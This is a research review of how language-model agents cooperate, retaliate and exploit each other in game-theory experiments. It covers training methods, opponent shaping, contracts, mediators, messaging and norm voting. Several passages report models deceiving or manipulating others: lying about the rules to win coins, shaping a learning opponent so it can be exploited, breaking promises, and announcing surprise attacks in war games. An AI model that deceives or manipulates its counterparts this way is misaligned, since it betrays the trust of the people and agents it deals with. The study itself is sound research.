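When you cooperate, you lose 2.5 points and your partner gains 25. By Wolfe and Plotkin's rule, cooperation is therefore worthwhile if your partner's degree of reciprocity is more than about 0.1. This threshold is much lower than in the prisoner's dilemma, yet ordinary self-play still led to greedy behavior. The models reported their hands truthfully, then requested all the coins anyway. Either they hardly responded to each other's greed, or the later benefits of cooperating were too irregular for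 them to learn from.

### What the trained models did

In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained with the full method earned 2.96 points a round with copies of themselves, out of a possible 3, while those trained with β set to 0 earned 1.0. The full-method models also cooperated with a program that always cooperates. Against one that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected. So p was high and q was low, as in tit-for-tat. Grim trigger would do the same against these two programs, but in a published example the model resumed cooperating once its partner did.

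The table gives average points per round in the other two games. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players were programs. Trust-and-Split needs players that can write messages, so its cooperators and greedy players were trained models.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperators | about 128 each | 49.9 each |
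| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment model and greedy player | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment model and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split were trained on summed rewards, in which each player is rewarded with both players' points, as under Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward. Such training gives a model little reason to retaliate. It produced the best results when two such models played each other and the worst when one played a greedy player. Against the greedy player, these cooperators would have earned 25 points by giving up coins only when they held the losing hand. They earned less than that, so they must often have asked for too little when they held the winning hand.

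The Advantage Alignment models gave up some of the gains from cooperation but were much harder to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player earned 30.0 points a round against them, less than the 41.6 the models earned with each other. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

The averages for the Advantage Alignment models are a little misleading because they combine two very different outcomes. In both splitting games, two of the eight training runs ended up earning what greedy players earn. If those two earned exactly 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to what full cooperation earns.

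The failed runs may also explain some of the exploitation of cooperators. If the two failed models treated cooperators in Trust-and-Split as the ordinary greedy models did, the other six would have earned about 43 points a round and the cooperators about 44, which isn't exploitation. The same calculation for Split No-Comm gives about 131 for the six models and 114 for the cooperators. In that game the successful models probably did take advantage of the cooperators, since a self-interested player has no reason to spare partners who never retaliate.

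Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a technical fault. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words during play drifted away from those calculated during training, which caused bad updates and then garbled answers. Better software might fix this. They also tried the same settings, without tuning them, on Olmo 3 7B, a model from another developer, and all three runs broke down after about 400 steps. The successes are therefore limited to one small model from 2024.

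They also removed parts of the method one at a time, running each variant three times. Without the older versions as opponents, the models turned greedy in Split No-Comm (82.7). Without the comparison between games with the same random events, they earned only 27.0 in Trust-and-Split. Removing the added term lowered results in all three games to about the greedy level, even with the older opponents kept.

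Piche and colleagues tested their models only on the games used in training. Tennant and colleagues tested theirs on games with new payoffs, though those models may have passed by using a shortcut. We don't know whether a model that has learned to punish greedy requests for coins would also respond to a defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Can another model learn to exploit them?

Testing a model with a fixed set of partners may miss weaknesses that an opponent trained against it would exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new copies of Qwen-2.5-7B to score as highly as possible in Trust-and-Split against an opponent whose weights stayed fixed.

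Piche and colleagues began with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit it, and the gap in their scores kept growing. One of the small model's tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted this, and in the published example its reasoning dealt with the arithmetic but not the possibility of deception. The small model also began to exploit GPT-5 Nano, again at low effort, after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran that test only once.

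Against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the new model never gained an advantage. It learned to cooperate instead, because that was what scored best.

This comparison favours the Advantage Alignment model, which had trained extensively on this game, while GPT-OSS had no such practice. GPT-OSS might also have noticed a lie about rock, paper, scissors if it had reasoned for longer. Resisting exploitation is easy on its own, because a greedy model can do it by asking for all the coins every time. It is harder to make cooperation the most profitable response, as the Advantage Alignment model did, so that a partner that only seeks points will learn to cooperate with it.

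The new model may not have learned to reciprocate, however. Tran and Yu trained a model against a rival that copied the model's last price, the pricing version of tit-for-tat, and the model learned to keep its prices high. But when two such models played each other and one was forced to cut its price by 10%, the other didn't react, so the cut was profitable. In all three runs, the model learned to avoid provoking retaliation, but it didn't learn to retaliate.

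### Shaping an opponent in order to exploit it

The Advantage Alignment models had fixed weights in that test, so no opponent could change how they played in later games. Garcia Segura and colleagues examined what can happen to a model that is still learning.

Two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it played against each other. One was an ordinary learner, whose weights changed after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, played five games in a row before its weights changed. Its reward was its total over all five games, so it could be rewarded for changing its opponent's behaviour from one game to the next. Its prompt also included a running count of the outcomes in those games.

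Defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, with the other payoffs unchanged. By the end, the shaper was earning 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10. The opponent was cooperating almost all the time while the shaper almost always defected, although the opponent would have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting.

The shaper had reached this point in stages. Its cooperation rate dropped sharply, then held steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally fell to almost nothing. By then the opponent may have been defecting too rarely to learn that defecting was better. When an ordinary learner got a running count of the outcomes within each game, both players still ended at 1 point a round, so the extra information alone didn't produce the shaper's result. The shaper also earned at least 3.95 points a round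 against opponents that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

The same method can also produce cooperation if the shaper gains enough from it. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. The opponent learned to cooperate, and the shaper earned 5.88 while the opponent earned 2.86. In the Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners earned 1.30 each on average, while a shaper and its opponent earned 3.96 each.

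Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points didn't work, because the shaper ended up cooperating while its opponent defected, much like Piche and colleagues' cooperators. In principle, the shaper could have raised the total by retaliating to make defection unprofitable, but each retaliation would have lowered the total first.

The same agent can exploit one opponent and cooperate with another. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for the learning rule that would earn an agent the most over its lifetime. They worked with small neural networks, not language models. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperated in 16.4% of rounds by the end, while its opponent cooperated in 92.9%. Two agents using the rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final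 rounds. Such an agent would look cooperative if tested only against copies of itself, so developers also need to test it against weaker learners.

Lee and colleagues also planned to include Advantage Alignment in a tournament, but left it out because it did not reproduce its published results in their checks. They tested the original version for small networks. Piche and colleagues have released the code for their language-model version, so others can check it directly.

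### Would more varied partners be enough?

Advantage Alignment needs to know the other player's advantages during training. That is easy when one developer runs both players, but a company training against another company's model wouldn't normally have this information. (The finished model doesn't need it.)

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning might be enough if the partners are varied. The researchers trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with each move based on the whole history of the game. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against simple programs with randomly chosen chances of cooperating after each possible outcome. The models weren't told which kind of opponent they faced.

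These models learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the random programs, or told the models who they were playing, they ended up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. A model that meets many unknown opponents learns to work out what each one is doing and adapt to it during the game.
2. Its willingness to adapt makes it exploitable. A new model trained against it learned to extort cooperation from it.
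3. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

Nobody appears to have tried this method on a language model. Piche and colleagues' models trained with β = 0 played against older versions of themselves and still became greedy, but older versions of one model vary much less than random strategies do.

Tran and Yu's results support the idea that the choice of partners matters. A model can't learn to retaliate against a partner that never defects. Besides the rival that copied prices, Tran and Yu trained models against one that cheated, undercutting the high price by 10 to 25% in about half the rounds. These models learned to match its cuts, which is tit-for-tat. When copies of them played each other, they kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine runs.

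But varied partners can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries. The best response to the cheater was a price war, a deep cut that would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds. The models tried it only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses and never learned it. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one in ten of the model's responses and trained it on the results, the model learned to start price wars. In three of four runs, however, it started them only in situations like those where they had been forced. A language model may therefore need to reciprocate at least occasionally before training on its own play can make it do so reliably.

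### More than two players

All of these results for language models come from games with two players. A version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups already exists, and Duque and colleagues report good results with it in small networks that harvest a shared resource. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* gives the formula, which adds up one term for each of the other players:

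A(t) + β · γ · [the model's own past advantages] · [B₁(t) + B₂(t) + …]

The formula uses the model's own past advantages, which don't distinguish between the other players. If one neighbour exploits the model while another helps it, and the model does badly overall, the formula favours moves that hurt both neighbours, even if the model could have singled out the one who exploited it. With two players, a bad result usually means that the partner defected, but in a group the training rule would also need to track who was responsible.

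## Do prompts, communication or enforceable rules work better than training?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, let models message each other, or change the rules under which the models interact. Enforceable rules have the best results so far, but almost nobody has compared any of these methods with training on the same task.

### Four ways to change the rules

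The fullest comparison is *CoopEval*, the study in which newer models nearly always defected in single-round games. Tewolde and colleagues used the same six models (counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning separately) and the same instruction to maximise points, and the models played in every combination. There were four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** mutual cooperation pays 2 points each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
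- **Public goods game:** each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it in a pot. The pot grows by half, and the players split it equally.
- **Trust Game:** an investor decides whether to entrust another $4 to a partner who already holds $1. The partner's business quadruples the money. Without seeing the investor's choice, the partner decides whether to share it equally.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets 2 extra and the dearer one loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other.

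To each game, Tewolde and colleagues added one of four mechanisms, which are easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma.

Under repetition, the same players have a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. With these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns at least as much as defecting when the chance of another round is at least one-half.

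**Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A player that defects can therefore lose the cooperation of later partners. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, which helps players tell unprovoked defections from justified ones.

Players can hand their move to a mediator, a program that follows a published plan. A good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If your partner has delegated, you earn 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting on your own, because the mediator then defects on your partner's behalf. If your partner hasn't delegated, the mediator defects for you, which is your best move anyway. In effect, the mediator is a conditional cooperator that can respond in the same round.

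Under a **contract**, players agree to payments that depend on their moves, and the agreement binds them once everyone has signed. Suppose a defector must pay the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, you now earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting (3 − 2). Against a defector, you also earn 2 by cooperating (0 + 2) and 1 by defecting (1 − 2 + 2). Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice in both cases.

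The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all the players voted, and they played under the winner.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable among self-interested players under repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts. The first two also require a high enough chance of further rounds. Universal defection is stable too, so theory can't determine which mechanism will work best in practice. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages are the published scores, and the other columns convert the published points for each game to the same scale.

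| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

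Contracts had the highest average, but repetition nearly matched them in the prisoner's dilemma and beat them in the Trust Game. Contracts had their largest advantage in the three-player game, where withholding a contribution also punishes innocent players but a contract charges only the defector.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model scored best. The average score rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. So part of the shortfall in the table comes from weaker models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.24 with a mediator because it often failed to delegate.

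A high group score doesn't mean that every model was treated fairly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation yields, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, though its results varied greatly between runs. A badly designed contract can just move points from one signer to another. Tewolde and colleagues add that payments can't make up for some losses, and that agents who cooperate with each other may be colluding against everyone else.

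The models usually justified their choices by citing their own payoff or what a rational opponent would do, and almost never by citing a social norm. If a model cooperates only because of a contract, it has no reason to continue after the contract ends.

### When partners change

The average score fell from 0.587 to 0.321 when partners changed every round, even though players could see each other's records. It fell further, to 0.227, when players could see fuller records, which should have helped.

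The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. If later partners see only that defection, the player who retaliated looks like a cheat, which is the flaw in image scoring. The fuller record has the information to correct this mistake, but the models didn't use it well. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

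One reason may be the amount of text. The fuller record is a nested list of who did what to whom, and in the prisoner's dilemma the models scored better when the record covered two rounds (1.54 points) than three (1.36) or four (1.41). The gossip in Zhu and colleagues' study raised cooperation far more, and it gave players a judgement in words instead of a list to interpret.

Longer records can also reduce cooperation between players who never change partners. In *The Memory Curse*, copies of seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when shown two past rounds, but 20.6% when shown 80.

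Shortening the history is therefore a very easy way to get more cooperation from some models. But it also makes players forgive everyone, because a player who sees only two rounds can't distinguish a partner who has slipped twice from one who has cheated fifty times. The study used only copies of the same model, so no opponent was trying to exploit this.

### Lessons that made models worse

Other prompts give the model advice. Jung and colleagues' one-sentence reminder helped Qwen, and Kundu and colleagues got self-interested models to cooperate by describing each model's partner as similar to it. But advice can backfire, as Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* when they tried to teach cooperation through a series of games.

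Groups of four models, one each from the Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, played a three-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the results and wrote a lesson of a few sentences, which the researchers put at the start of the models' later prompts. The paper calls this "training", although the models' weights never changed. The final test was a ten-round public goods game in which a player could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player.

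| Lessons in the prompt | Average tokens per player in the final game |
|---|---|
| Neutral advice after each game | 251.1 |
| None | 211.7 |
| From the short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| From all the games, in random order | 182.0 |
| From all the games, simple to complex | 153.6 |

The practice games explain much of this. They had only a few rounds, the models knew when they would end, and cooperation broke down by the last round. After the four-player game, Claude concluded that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". This is reasonable advice for a three-round game, but the models applied it to a longer game with punishment. One DeepSeek player cited it as its reason for defecting immediately. Madmoun and Lahlou found this "learned pessimism" in 62% of the reasoning they examined, compared with under 5% when the lessons were neutral phrases such as "Consider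 your options carefully".

Pessimism about cooperation can't explain the whole loss, because punishment destroyed at least 46 tokens per player on average. Each player received 20 tokens a round, so a group that never contributed and never punished would have finished with 200 tokens each, but the average was 153.6. The lessons seem to have made players both expect little cooperation and pay to punish each other.

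The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In another part of the study, what appears to be the same game with no lessons averaged 184.4 tokens instead of 211.7. That difference is almost as large as the one between no lessons and the shuffled lessons. Claude also wrote all the strategic lessons, and Madmoun and Lahlou didn't try starting with games in which cooperation succeeds.

### What a single word can do

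Madmoun and Lahlou had much more success with messages. They used a four-player Stag Hunt in which everyone earns 10 points if all four hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3. Groups of four different models never cooperated without messages. When each player could first broadcast one word, the models usually said "stag", and the groups cooperated 96.7% of the time.

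In this stag hunt, nobody has a reason to lie. If the others hunt the stag, a player earns 10 by joining them and 3 by not joining. The players only need to know what the others will do, and one word is enough to tell them. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever anyone has promised, which is why Tewolde and colleagues don't count non-binding messages as a cooperation mechanism.

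Messages did less well in the public goods game with punishment. They raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the players' tokens, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. At those contribution levels, players would have averaged about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them if nobody had been punished. The average loss from punishment must therefore have roughly doubled, from about 73 to 158 tokens per player. Madmoun and Lahlou say that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

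When the researchers raised the multiplier on the pot from 1.6 to 4, players who could talk contributed everything. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 gives a player back one token for each token they contribute, so there is no longer a dilemma.

### How honest messages make forgiveness affordable

Messages can do more for reciprocity when players might defect by accident. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. A program reversed 10% of their moves at random, and the players were told that moves could be unintended. After choosing a move, a player could write one sentence for its partner to read before the next round.

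The researchers told some players to be benevolent, told others to deceive, and gave a third, neutral group no special character. After rounds in which both players defected, neutral players returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. This was a clear improvement, but they still usually kept defecting.

In one game without messages, two neutral players fell into the same alternating retaliation as two tit-for-tat players after a mistake, and ended up defecting permanently. In a game with messages, one player said it was defecting this time but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in the next round.

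A calculation shows why such a message is useful. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection and the chance of another round is 70%, as the prompt stated. If you try cooperating, you gain about 3.7 points on average if your partner is willing to follow, and lose 1 point per attempt if not. Trying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a willing partner is above about 21%.

Suppose you think there is only a 10% chance that your partner is willing to cooperate, so you keep defecting. Your partner then writes that it wants to cooperate. If willing partners always write this and unwilling ones do so only 1% of the time, the chance that your partner is willing rises to 92%, and forgiveness is worth trying. But if unwilling partners write it 89% of the time, the chance rises only to 11%, so the message is almost useless.

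The deceptive players promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected. They broke 84% of their promises, while neutral players broke about 1% and benevolent players none. In the two-player game, this hurt the deceivers too, because their partners stopped cooperating.

In a group, lying greatly raised the liar's score. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had four players share a supply of apples that shrank if too few players spent their turns cleaning up waste. A lone deceiver among three benevolent players scored 3.8 points a round when players couldn't send messages and 7.1 when they could, while each benevolent player's score fell from 2.1 to 1.4. The deceiver claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which it was taking apples. The others couldn't withhold the benefits of cleaning from the deceiver alone, so they had no way to reciprocate.

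A developer with access to a model's weights could try to detect lies from its activations. The researchers trained a classifier that perfectly separated the deceptive players' false promises from their sincere ones, although only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. They read the activations while the player was stating its move, so the classifier may only have detected the move itself.

These players lied because the prompt told them to, but models may also lie without being told to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest. In the war games of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), public messages made war less common overall. GPT-5 used them in some games to propose informal safeguards against surprise attack, and in others to announce an immediate attack.

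### Letting models vote on a norm

The players in all these experiments knew how their moves affected their scores. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the players didn't have this information and could set their own norm.

The players fished from a shared lake. In each round, they chose how hard to fish, ate part of their catch, and could pay to punish someone. They then saw how a few others had done, proposed a rule in plain language and voted on the proposals. Everyone saw the winning rule before the next round. A run ended when the fish ran out, a player starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

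To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed the vote, the information about other players' results, or both in tests with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| What the players had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Vote and others' results | about 23 |
| Others' results only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

(The second figure is not in the paper but follows from its overall average of 21.0.) The vote helped, but information about others' results added nothing on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that players may copy whoever is doing well at the moment, and that can be the player who is overfishing the shared lake. Groups that started with selfish beliefs did particularly well with the vote alone, lasting 38 rounds.

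The benefit depended heavily on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds, while the other two models' groups averaged 32. In a lake where fish multiplied quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit because it raised its fishing targets cautiously, whereas GPT-4o barely changed its targets.

Taking less wasn't always the better norm. In the fast-growing lake, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic beliefs caught too little and starved. This task differs from reciprocity because the rule concerns how much to take rather than how to treat a particular partner. But it shows that models can sometimes write a useful norm for themselves if they are given a way to adopt it together.

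### Choosing between these methods and training

The right method depends on what you control. The operator of an online marketplace, for example, could hold a deposit from every buying and selling agent and, if an agent breaks a deal, pay its deposit to the victim. This would work even with entirely selfish agents built by different companies. But the operator must be able to observe the relevant actions and enforce the payments, and the deposits wouldn't protect agents that deal with each other outside the marketplace.

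Messages can work without an enforcer, but only if partners usually tell the truth and there is a way to stop cooperating with those who don't. Voting on a norm requires a shared procedure and models that can learn from its results. A prompt requires only someone to write it, but small changes in wording can have large effects, and the advice may not suit the next game.

Training needs a developer who can change the model's weights. Its main advantage is that the model keeps its trained behaviour even where nobody enforces the rules. Its main limitation is that developers can train only their own models, not those models' partners. Tewolde and colleagues object that cooperative training also relies on the goodwill of developers and users, since a selfish user would prefer a selfish model. This is a strong objection to training unconditional cooperation but a weaker one to training reciprocity,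 which can serve the user's own interests by making partners more willing to cooperate.

No published study appears to have compared norm training with contracts, mediators or an added message channel on the same task. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* comes closest to a direct comparison. An instruction to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games, while training with Advantage Alignment usually worked in all three. The comparison covers only one small model and one kind of prompt. *The Memory Curse* includes both fine-tuning and changes to the visible history, but it uses them to explain why cooperation declines, not to compare them as remedies. Tewolde and colleagues leave fine-tuned models to future work, as do Madmoun and Lahlou.

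The methods can also interfere with each other. In the coin-splitting game, training for points alone taught a model to lie in its messages.
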